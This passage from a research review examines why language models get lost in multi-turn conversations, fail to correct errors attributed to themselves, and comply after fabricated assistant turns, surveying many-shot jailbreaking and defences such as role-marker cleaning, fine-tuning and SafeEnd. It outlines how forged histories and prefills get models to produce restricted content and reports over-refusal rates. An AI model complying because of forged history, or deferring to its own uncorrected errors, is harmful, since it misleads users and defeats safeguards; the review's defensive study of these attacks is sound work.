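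Premature answers seem to be part of the reason. In the snowball problem, a model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours, when the right answer is five. In conversations about code and maths, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. But models did not choose their timing at random, and they may well wait more often on problems they find clearer, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to answering early.

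The length of the answers suggests more directly that models build on their earlier attempts. In three of the four tasks examined, each new attempt was longer than the last. Even correct programs were 27% longer when the instruction came in pieces, as though the model had patched its old answer instead of starting again.

The clearest evidence that the earlier conversation does damage comes from two remedies tested on the code, database, maths and function-calling tasks. One added a final user message that restated every piece. The other restated all the pieces so far in every message.

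| Model | Full instruction | All pieces in one message | Piece by piece | Piece by piece, then all restated | Pieces so far restated every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

A model that has just read the final restatement has the same information as one that received all the pieces in a single message, and differs only in having an earlier conversation in its context. GPT-4o-mini still scored 18 points lower in this setting, and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. Gathering the information in one place therefore recovered about half of the loss. Some of the remaining loss is probably due to deference to wrong attempts, although the history also contained the user's scattered messages, which might have distracted the models too.

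Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead attribute the drop in performance to models misunderstanding what the user intends, and argue that the models' underlying ability is intact. They report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding significantly reduced the drop in several models. Their explanation fits the finding that restating the instruction recovered half of the loss. It explains less well why a model that has the full instruction still does worse after a bad start.

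### A 2026 rerun and attempts to train the problem away

Newer models still do worse when an instruction arrives in pieces, though the drop is smaller. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test on five models in September 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest drop, so a model's performance on single questions is a poor guide to how well it handles a conversation.

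These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the rerun used temperature 0 and scored only the final reply. GPT-4o lost about 28 points out of 100 in the original experiment, averaged over the six tasks, and 19 in the rerun. In the rerun, GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was less than a third smaller than that of GPT-4o, a much older model from the same company. Li and colleagues also replaced the models' earlier replies with neutral text, which raised scores a little on average but lowered them for some models and tasks.

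Researchers have tried to remove this weakness through training. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model both for solving the task and for holding back while the request is still ambiguous. Training starts with short conversations, where it is easier to tell which reply earned the reward, and moves on to longer ones. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) proposes a form of on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own replies and learns from how a teacher model rates them. Li and colleagues review such work and conclude that changes to training or to the handling of context can reduce the drop in performance.

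Rewarding a model for holding back teaches it to avoid writing a bad turn, but gives it little practice in rejecting one that is already in the transcript, as in a fabricated history. Even a large improvement on piecemeal instructions would therefore be weak evidence that the model resists fabricated histories better, unless the researchers also tested it on them.

### Drifting confidence

A model's confidence in an answer may also change as it discusses the answer, even if the answer stays the same. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) expected models to become more confident as they elaborated on their own replies. The study compared the confidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 stated at the start and end of conversations, each made up of a question and four neutral follow-up requests, such as one for more detail.

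Claude's stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 and Gemini's barely changed. Almost all of the change came from open-ended questions, where Claude's confidence fell by 9.4 points and GPT-5.2's rose by 2.6. No model's confidence changed on factual questions. Only Claude's overall fall was statistically significant, and each model answered just 15 questions in this condition, five of them open-ended.

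Harshavardhan also reports that conversation kept calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from improving. When Gemini was asked the same question five times in separate sessions, its calibration error fell from 0.327 in the first session to 0.005 in the second and stayed there. But separate sessions share no memory, so a model can't improve from one to the next. The fall more likely reflects a fault in the scoring or in the order of the data, which casts doubt on the preprint's other calibration figures too. The preprint's results on stated confidence are a reason to test each model separately before assuming that models grow more certain of what they have already said.

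## The same error under the user's name and the model's own

Putting the same false sentence under the user's label and the assistant's can show whether the assistant's label makes it more misleading. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 openly released models questions with one error added to either the user's message or the assistant's reply, keeping the question and the error's wording the same. The models often corrected the error when it seemed to come from the user but let it stand when it seemed to be their own. Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot.

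### One error in two places

In the user version of a test item, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model writes a new reply. In the assistant version, the user asks only the question, and the model continues from a prefill that contains the wrong answer. In Tsui's example, the model tells the user that the answer is 2, but when the "3" is in its own reply, it ends its turn without adding anything.

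Accuracy is the share of items on which the model still arrives at the right answer. The blind spot compares accuracy in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on the model-attributed error / accuracy on the user-attributed error).

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but from only 28.4% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 1 − 0.284/0.80 = 0.645, or 64.5%. A value of 0 means that the model recovers equally often in both cases, so even a model that rarely recovers from errors can score 0.

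The comparison is meant to rule out ignorance as the reason a model leaves an error uncorrected. A model that doesn't know the right answer should fail in both versions, so a model that corrects the user but not itself has the knowledge and fails to use it.

Tsui built three sets of items. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with an answer that is off by one or the wrong way round. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school maths problems. For each one, GPT-4.1 wrote a mistake into a worked solution and carried it through to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with solutions in which a language model had made a real mistake. These mistakes are still off-policy for the tested models, because a different model made them.

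### Fourteen open models and two closed ones

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over the 14 models and three sets. None of the models reasons at length before answering, and the Qwen3 models ran with their reasoning mode off. The table gives the models' average accuracy. The last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the assistant's reply.

| Set | Error in the user's message | Error in the assistant's reply | Error in the assistant's reply, then "Wait" |
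|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 (trivial questions) | 0.910 | 0.499 | 0.957 |
| GSM8K-SC (school maths) | 0.881 | 0.183 | 0.796 |
| PRM800K-SC (harder maths) | 0.620 | 0.200 | 0.504 |

Dividing these averages gives a blind spot of about 45% on the trivial questions, 79% on school maths and 68% on harder maths. Tsui describes the effect as consistent across model families and sizes, but on the trivial questions Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own replies and Qwen3-14B from only 0.4%.

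Part of the blind spot may be a tendency to stop. A reply that already states an answer looks finished, so the most likely next token may be the one that ends the turn. Stopping there would count as a failure to correct the error, even though the model added nothing to support it. Qwen3-14B's score of 0.4% on questions this easy probably doesn't mean that it was defending its answers.

Most closed models do not let developers write the start of a reply, so Tsui could test only a few. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the harder maths problems, moving the error from the user's message into the assistant's reply lowered each model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points, from 38.2% to 8.0% for Haiku and from 87.7% to 57.6% for Sonnet. Yet Haiku's blind spot on that set was 78.9% and Sonnet's was 34.4%, because the formula divides the drop by accuracy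 on the user's errors, which was much lower for Haiku. A large blind spot can therefore reflect weakness at the task as well as a difference in how the model treats its own text.

The effect also appears outside arithmetic. On puzzles about logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, four of the open models had an average blind spot of 62.8%.

### The label or the position

Moving the error from the user's message to the assistant's reply changes its position as well as its label. The model responds to an error in the user's message by starting a new turn, but when the error is in the assistant's reply, the model is partway through a turn and nobody has asked it to check anything. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot vary the label and the position separately, and so makes claims about "conversational role" but not about authorship.

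Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to isolating the label's effect. They put a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning, then asked the model to check its work, using the same request each time. In four of the five conditions, they also added an exact copy of the claim under another label: a user message, a user message beginning with "Wait", the output of a calculator tool, or a note in the system's memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly named and rejected the wrong claim.

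The experiment covered 12 combinations of nine models and three kinds of problem, with 30 cases each. The best outside label raised the rate of explicit correction by 17 to 93 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant in 10 combinations, and in the other two the model already caught at least two-thirds of the errors. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the wrong claim in 53% of maths cases when it appeared only in the model's reasoning and in 93% when a copy arrived as a user message.

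Besides changing the label, the copy repeats the claim and singles it out, so the model no longer has to find the error among its other steps. None of the five conditions repeats the claim in a separate assistant message, which would show the effect of repetition alone. In a side experiment on one Qwen model, Chen and colleagues marked off the claim with brackets or tags that carried no role, and found that the boundary and the role each added to the effect.

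They also found that models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and that changing the label made errors more visible without improving final answers. The 64.5% is based on final answers, so if a new turn and a request to check are enough for a model to answer correctly under any label, much of the gap Tsui measured may come from making the model continue an unfinished reply.

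Models also rarely accepted a wrong claim labeled as coming from an outside source (at most 3.3% of the time by default), but a single instruction to trust it without checking removed this resistance.

### Few corrections in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used in post-training. People who write or choose model answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. To check this, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in public training sets. In five sets for ordinary chat models, the median example contained none of these words, and the 95th percentile was one. In two sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

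The counts probably exaggerate the contrast, because reasoning transcripts are much longer than ordinary answers and words like "however" often have nothing to do with a mistake. But the models' own replies fit the explanation. On school maths problems, they used 179.5% more of these words when the error was the user's than when it was their own.

If models can correct themselves but seldom start to, starting the correction for them should help. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" helped less. Qwen3-14B averaged 0.117 over the three sets with its reasoning mode off, 0.868 with "Wait" added, and 0.843 with its reasoning mode on. The weights are the same in all three cases, so the model already had the ability to correct itself.

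Every item in the benchmark contains an error, however, so the word "Wait" is always a good hint. In ordinary text, it often comes before a change of mind. Tsui does not report what happens when "Wait" follows a correct answer, and the benchmark would not penalize a model that then abandoned the answer.

### A direction inside the model

To find out what differs inside the model, Tsui recorded the internal state of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at the last token of the error. Subtracting the state in the user version from the state in the assistant version, and averaging over many items, gives what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction:

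*d* = average of (*h*(assistant version) − *h*(user version)),

where *h* is the internal state. The direction from one set of questions resembled the directions from the others far more than chance would predict, starting from the middle layers. It therefore does not depend on the content of a particular set.

Tsui then tested whether this direction affects corrections. While a model processed an error in its own reply, Tsui subtracted a multiple of *d* from its state in one layer, which moved the state towards the one it would have had if the error were the user's. This is called steering. The direction came from the school maths problems only. On those problems, steering with a multiple of 3 raised Llama's accuracy on errors in its own replies from 1.9% to 25.8%, compared with 65.2% when the error was really in the user's message. On the trivial questions, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 48.6%.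 Random directions of the same size did not raise accuracy.

Steering worked less well in Qwen. On school maths, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 19.0% to 31.4%, well below the 89.5% Qwen reached on users' errors, and on the trivial questions it had no more effect than a random direction. Across the five combinations of model and question set where steering clearly worked, it closed about 15% to 71% of the gap. At a multiple of 5, Llama sometimes wrote a new assistant header before its correction, as if its own text had become a message from the user.

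These results are good evidence that the models represent the role of a piece of text and that this representation influences whether they correct it. But the direction comes from the same pair of versions, so it also mixes the label with the position in the conversation. A state representing that a new turn is about to begin might work as well as one representing that somebody else wrote the text.

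"Wait" seems to work differently. Tsui found that the word barely moved the models' states along the conversational-role direction, although accuracy rose sharply. A model can therefore reconsider its text without treating it as someone else's.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a formal theory of the blind spot. It follows a small disturbance in the model's internal state from step to step. A matrix *F* describes how a disturbance at the first step changes the state at the last, and its spectral radius *ρ* is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly, repeated use of *F* makes disturbances die out if *ρ* is below 1 and lets some persist or grow if it is 1 or more. The July 2026 preprint claims that the blind spot exists if and only if *ρ* ≥ 1, and that a word like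 "Wait" triggers a correction if and only if its relative effect on the model's state, *κ*, exceeds a threshold:

*κ* > (1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*).

The two claims are inconsistent. At *ρ* = 1 the threshold is zero, and above 1 it is negative, so any word would pass. The paper calls the threshold "vacuous" in this range, which is where its first claim places the blind spot. It illustrates the effect of "Wait" at *ρ* = 0.95, where under its theory there is nothing to correct. The proof also contradicts itself, since it derives that *κ* must be below the threshold and then concludes that *κ* must be above it.

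The argument for the first claim depends on a user's error being fixed text and the model's own error being a disturbance in its internal state. In Tsui's benchmark both errors are fixed text that the researcher inserted, so this difference cannot explain the results. Petrova and Vejsiu's experiments don't support the theory either. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% across four models when no remedy is applied, but their own figures for those models average about 36%. The 64.5% is identical to Tsui's average for 14 different models. The preprint is therefore weak support for any explanation of the blind spot.

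### Mistakes the models really made

A researcher who inserts an error can choose one that the model is able to fix, but a model may not be able to fix its natural errors. Tsui tested some natural errors, using wrong answers that three small models had given and left uncorrected, which other researchers had already collected. Tsui showed each model its own wrong answer in the user's message and counted how often it then reached the right one.

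The models did so in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 9.9% of its own maths errors shown in this way, compared with 65.2% of the inserted errors in school maths problems. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 6.4% and 89.5%. Leaving out the two hardest sources of natural errors raised the rates to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

Moving the error to the user's message did not lead to a correction for around nine out of ten natural errors. The models may not have known the right answer, or may have been unable to find the mistake in a long solution. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims, but they had extracted each claim and asked about it directly, so the model did not have to find it.

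The blind spot formula is not useful here. The collections contain only errors that the models did not correct, so accuracy in the assistant version is zero by definition, and the formula would give 100% for any model that caught even one error in the user version. Tsui instead treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that models had the knowledge to catch. Even that range may overstate the influence of the label, because some recoveries could come from a second attempt at the problem. Measuring how many do would require asking the models the original question again without showing them the error.

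The 64.5% therefore describes one specific situation, in which a model can usually fix an error and the error sits in a reply the model is still writing. It does not mean that models could have caught 64.5% of the errors they make in ordinary use. Tsui likewise calls the size of the effect a property of the controlled design. The natural errors come from small models and difficult problems, so they may be a poor guide to how often stronger models miss errors they could have fixed.

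### Checking finished work

People often ask a model to check work it has already finished, so the error is in a completed turn and the request gives the model a reason to look for it. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 968 dialogues in which an assistant uses outside tools, with errors inserted in the turns of both users and assistants. The 12 models tested found the user's errors reliably but struggled with the assistant's, and they did much worse at repairing their own earlier mistakes than at diagnosing errors in other people's dialogues. This setting is closer to real use than an unfinished reply, but the comparison between user and assistant errors is looser, because a user's mistake may not be as easy or hard to spot as an assistant's mistake in calling a tool.

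*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, including code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song added five errors to each. The same model then reviewed the work in one of four settings. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the model reported.

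| Setting for the review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, finished work and original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session was significantly better than reviewing twice in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than reviewing once in the same session (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper had claimed a clear advantage over both. Song withdrew that claim after excluding one set of single-review results that could not be confirmed as genuine model output. With that set included, the difference from a single review would have been significant.

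The same-session reviews were also in Korean and the new-session reviews in English, so language could have affected the scores in either direction. If models had a blind spot close to 64.5% when checking finished work, a single review in the same session should have done much worse than one in a new session. The difference was small, which suggests that asking a model to check removes much of the blind spot, at least for one recent model and for deliberately inserted errors.

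### Training on corrections

If a shortage of corrections in the training data causes the blind spot, adding corrections should reduce it. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning transcripts from a public collection, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Over 98% of the transcripts were not about maths. The average blind spot across the three sets fell by 76.0%.

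| Set | User's error, before | Model's error, before | User's error, after | Model's error, after | Blind spot, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 0.797 | 0.136 | 0.678 | 0.619 | 82.9% → 8.8% |
| GSM8K-SC | 0.652 | 0.019 | 0.556 | 0.363 | 97.1% → 34.7% |
| PRM800K-SC | 0.181 | 0.020 | 0.295 | 0.232 | 88.9% → 21.2% |

Most of the improvement is real, since accuracy on the model's own errors rose sharply in every set. But accuracy on the user's errors fell by 12 points on the trivial questions and 10 points on school maths, which makes the blind spot look smaller. Measured against the original accuracy on users' errors, the remaining blind spot would be 22% on the trivial questions and 44% on school maths.

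The transfer from other subjects to maths suggests that the training taught a general habit of reconsidering. It does not prove that a lack of corrections caused the blind spot, because training can compensate for a weakness that has another cause. Two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning transcripts show a similar pattern. Their blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the models they came from, but the smaller model still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

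All of these figures are for errors that someone else inserted. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the improvement would carry over to a model's own mistakes. The researchers trained three small models on worked solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. To test a model, they cut a solution off just after its first error and let the model continue.

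The models usually noticed inserted errors but often missed natural ones. On Sudoku, the Qwen model noticed 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma model noticed 83% of inserted errors and 20% of natural ones. The Qwen model did better on multiplication, noticing 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them. The natural errors came from a copy of each model trained without inserted errors, so they were very close to the tested model's own mistakes but not strictly the same.

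The inserted errors were realistic. For multiplication, more than 95% of the natural errors that Wu and colleagues checked also appeared among 10,000 inserted errors sampled for the same step. They conclude that a model has to learn to catch mistakes in the contexts where it tends to make them. A likely reason is that a model assigns a higher probability to its own mistakes than to most mistakes inserted at random. The models in this study were tiny and the tasks narrow, so the failure may be less severe in larger models with more varied training.

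Fabricated turns are also inserted text, so training a model on inserted errors might help it reject fabricated turns more than catch its own mistakes. That would be useful against forged histories even if it did little for honesty about errors. Tsui did not test this, and evaluated the fine-tuned model only on maths and trivial questions, not on transcripts in which it appeared to have agreed to something harmful. Recovery training for safety uses transcripts like these.

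Tsui also reports no test of the fine-tuned model on errors in completed past turns or on correct earlier text. Without a test on correct text, we can't tell how often the model now abandons a right answer. Wu and colleagues did not count needless corrections either, as long as the corrected step was right. A model could therefore score well on both tests while constantly reopening questions it had already answered correctly, which would make it tiresome to talk to.

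## Fabricated histories in which the assistant has already complied

The errors in the previous experiments were mostly wrong sums, and a model that left them uncorrected did little harm. An attacker can use the same method to insert turns in which the assistant has already complied. This fabricated history may be short and concern only the current request, or it may be a long series of answers to other requests. Short and long histories probably work for different reasons, and most of the research on training concerns long ones.

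### A short history about one request

In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem (2025) tested short fabricated histories on 18 models from eight developers. They tried to elicit 11 kinds of restricted content, from a profane rant to instructions for a weapon, with five attempts at each on every model. They counted a task as a success if any attempt produced the content, and checked the outputs by hand.

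Sixteen of the 18 models produced restricted content, mostly on the first attempt. The two Llama 2 models resisted every time. Both sizes of Llama 3.1 produced restricted content for all 11 tasks, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so for six.

The results show which models can fail but not how often, because one success in five attempts counts the same as five successes. Russinovich and Salem also give no results for the same requests without the fabricated history. Some models would probably have written the swearing anyway, so the study does not measure deference.

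The researchers also noticed that a model that had complied on one topic could become more likely to reveal related details. They give no figures, but the observation fits the carryover effect that Simhi and colleagues measured.

Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies that check where the history came from. A provider could keep each conversation on its own servers so that nobody else can alter it, although storing every user's history would be expensive. Or it could sign the history cryptographically and reject any version that doesn't match the signature. An openly released model would itself have to refuse unsigned histories, and anyone who runs the weights could presumably train that behaviour away.

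Either remedy would also block harmless uses, such as a developer writing sample assistant turns to show the model a format, unless the provider made an exception. Neither would catch a fabricated dialogue pasted into a single user message, because the signature on that message would be valid.

Anthropic has ended prefills on its newer models, and in 2026 it began rejecting requests to some models if the developer has changed the messages before one of Claude's reasoning blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives the reason as distillation, in which people train other models on Claude's reasoning without permission. Developers can still send an altered history by dropping the reasoning blocks.

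### How the effect grows with the number of exchanges

A long fabricated history can make a model comply when a short one does not. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled a model's context with up to several hundred fabricated exchanges in which the assistant complies with a request it should refuse. On Claude 2.0, five exchanges had no effect, but 256 worked consistently.

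The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B on yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy. About 128 exchanges were enough to make every model give the undesirable answers, including Llama 2 70B, one of the two models that resisted Russinovich and Salem's short histories. These results don't conflict, because agreeing with an unpleasant statement is much milder than writing instructions for a weapon. Still, resistance to a short history is weak evidence of resistance to a long one.

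Counting successful attacks says little while success is still rare, so Anil and colleagues also measured the loss, which is minus the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer. The lower the loss, the more likely the answer. In all their tests, the loss followed a power law:

loss = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*.

Here *n* is the number of fabricated exchanges, *C* sets how high the curve starts, *α* sets how quickly it falls, and *K* is a floor that the loss approaches but never goes below. If *K* is 0, taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

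log(loss) = log *C* − *α* log *n*.

The researchers call log *C* the intercept and *α* the slope, or exponent. They treat the intercept as a measure of how readily the model gives the harmful answer with no history. Strictly, *C* is the loss after one exchange, because the formula has no finite value at *n* = 0.

Suppose *K* = 0 and *α* = 0.5, so the loss is *C* divided by the square root of *n*, and suppose an attack starts to work when the loss falls to 1. The attack then needs *C*² exchanges. If training doubles *C* from 8 to 16, the number of exchanges needed quadruples from 64 to 256. The other rows of the table change the slope or the floor instead. All the numbers are illustrative.

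| *C* | *α* | *K* | Exchanges needed to bring the loss down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 | No number is enough |

Raising *C* only means that the attack needs a longer history. That may be enough to protect a model with a small context window, where the longer history may not fit. But context windows have grown, and Anil and colleagues found that combining a long history with another kind of attack can lower *C* again. They therefore think that only changing the slope or the floor would be a lasting remedy.

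### Why fine-tuning moved the start of the curve

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve through ordinary post-training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose as training went on, but the slope did not flatten. They then trained on the attack itself. In one experiment, they trained the model to give harmless replies to histories of up to ten fabricated exchanges and tested it on histories of up to 30. In another, a smaller version of Claude 2.0 wrote its own replies to such histories during reinforcement learning, and a preference model penalised the harmful ones. In both experiments, the intercept again rose without the slope flattening, and the floor *K* changed little.

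The likely reason is that refusal training makes a harmful answer less probable before the model has seen any examples, which raises the intercept, but doesn't slow in-context learning, the model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its context. The slope measures the speed of this learning, so each doubling of the history still cut the loss by the same proportion.

Two findings support this explanation. The loss followed power laws on six ordinary question sets with no harmful content, such as trivia and logic puzzles. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples on many tasks, and they also had steeper curves under attack. If the same circuits produce both effects, flattening the curve for harmful answers could damage the ability to learn from examples, which developers rely on. Anil and colleagues present the shared mechanism as a hypothesis, and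 two curves can have the same shape for different reasons.

In a long history, the examples seem to matter more than deference to the assistant's own words. When the researchers swapped the user and assistant labels, or replaced them with other words, the intercept changed a good deal but the slope hardly did. If the model were mainly deferring to its own statements, moving the harmful answers to the user's label should have weakened the effect of each added exchange. However, the model's internal representations of unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the real ones as the history grew, so a model may work out from a long dialogue which speaker is supposed to be the assistant, whatever the label.

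A short history contains too few examples to have much effect this way. Five exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, yet a single short history worked on 16 of the 18 models Russinovich and Salem tested. The comparison is rough because the models and requests differ. Still, a short history probably works by making it seem that the model has already agreed to this particular request, while a long one gives it a pattern to continue. Training a model to resist long histories may therefore leave it vulnerable to short ones, so developers should test both.

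### Fine-tuning combined with cleaning of role markers

A year later, a small study did flatten the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, worked with Llama 3.1 8B and combined fine-tuning with cleaning, in which the company hosting the model removes the real role markers from whatever the user types. A fabricated dialogue inside a user's message then has to use imitation markers, which the model should find less convincing. (Panickssery was also one of Anil's co-authors.)

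The fine-tuning set had about 4,000 examples. Some were long fabricated histories that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer, half of them with the standard role markers and half with imitations. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples. On the fabricated histories, the researchers trained the model only on the final reply, so it practised recovering from the harmful answers but not writing them.

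They tested the model on three sets of harmful requests, one of which came from the same source as the training data, and on histories in which the assistant insults the user. The table gives the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the longest histories that reliably fit. These were 28 exchanges for one set and 48 for the others.

| Test set | No defence | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
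|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful requests, third source | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Cleaning alone was enough for the harmful requests but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked so well partly because an 8-billion-parameter model struggles to interpret unfamiliar markers. If so, a larger model would benefit less. Cleaning also does nothing if the interface accepts assistant turns directly, because the fabricated turns then have real markers. Fine-tuning helped in both situations.

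With both defences in place, the loss stayed flat or rose slightly on three of the sets as exchanges were added, so more exchanges did not make the bad answer more likely. On the set from the same source as the training data, the loss still fell. The researchers estimate from that slope that the attack would start to work at about 256 exchanges, or 32,000 tokens, roughly four times the model's context window.

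Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the imitation markers in their training data. Without these markers, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training histories may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten exchanges and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on histories of up to 49 or 65 exchanges and tested on no more than 48. Their flat curves therefore don't show what happens beyond the trained length, where the earlier training failed.

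They also tried to show the model who had written each piece of text by adding one pattern to its internal state for user text and another for assistant text. After training, the model could identify the assistant's words perfectly, but it was no better at refusing when given a fabricated history. At least in this small model, telling the speakers apart was not enough to resist fabricated histories.

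In another variant, the researchers trained the model on the fabricated harmful answers as well as the final refusal. This flattened the curves very well, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning to give harmful answers.

### Effects on learning from examples and on conversation

Anil and colleagues had warned that protection might reduce a model's ability to learn from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with a task that gives no instructions. The model sees up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of "odd" and "even", and has to work out the rule. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original.

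A model can evidently learn to disregard examples of misbehaviour without losing its ability to follow other examples, at least when its training set includes puzzles that preserve that ability. But the study tested this on only one artificial task. It did not cover other ways developers use examples, such as to teach a house style or an unusual way of sorting documents.

On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the fine-tuned model refused significantly less often than the original, and it still refused truly harmful requests. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of short conversations, was 7.73, compared with 7.85 before fine-tuning, a difference well within chance. In long harmless chats, however, two judge models preferred the original model's replies.

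| Type of conversation | Judge | Fine-tuned model preferred | Original model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chats from real users | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 53% |
| Long chats from real users | GPT-4 | 18% | 53% |
| Long series of unrelated friendly exchanges | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 52% |
| Long series of unrelated friendly exchanges | GPT-4 | 20% | 59% |

Ackerman and Panickssery read the replies and attributed the preference to style, because the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Judged one at a time, both models' replies were equally appropriate. Style is a plausible explanation for the unrelated exchanges, where little depends on the context. In the real chats, though, a good reply has to use what came before. The judges were asked only which reply was more appropriate, so their preferences cannot rule out a small loss of coherence.

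It is unclear whether the fine-tuned model also became more likely to admit a factual mistake. All the bad histories in the study contained harmful answers or insults, and the researchers did not test the model on inserted errors like Tsui's.

### A refusal placed after the request

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, propose SafeEnd, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adds one fixed exchange after the user's request, consisting of a harmful question and a refusal. The model never wrote this refusal, so SafeEnd exploits deference to fabricated turns and does nothing to reduce it. The method probably benefits from the persistence of refusals that Simhi and colleagues observed.

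The researchers compared SafeEnd with MTSA and MUSE, two methods that fine-tune the model on harmful multi-turn conversations. The table shows the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B for a long fabricated history and a gradually escalating attack. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless requests in one of two test sets that the model refused.

| Defence | Long fabricated history | Gradual escalation | Over-refusal |
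|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 77.0% | 9.0% |
| MTSA (fine-tuning) | 28.0% | 34.5% | not given |
| MUSE (fine-tuning) | 25.0% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 0.0% | 9.2% |

MUSE more than halved both attack success rates but tripled over-refusal. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning reduced over-refusal in the same base model, though on a different benchmark. Their training set included ordinary conversations, which may have trained the model not to refuse just because a history is long.

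The effect of the added refusal depends heavily on its position. A refusal at the start of the history lowered the success rate only to 58.0%, and one in the middle lowered it to 42.5%. Anil and colleagues similarly found that refusals placed before a history of 205 exchanges reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%, whereas warnings placed both before and after it reduced the rate to 2%. The most recent text seems to have the most influence, as it did with the refusals and errors in genuine turns.

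Some results in the preprint are reasons for caution until somebody replicates it. MUSE lowered the attack success rate on Llama by 59% to 61% in all eight combinations of attack and question set, which is unusually regular for such different attacks. The preprint also gives conflicting success rates for long histories of 32 exchanges on undefended Qwen2.5-7B, reporting 39.5% in one place and 22.0% in another, where 39.5% is the rate at 256 exchanges.

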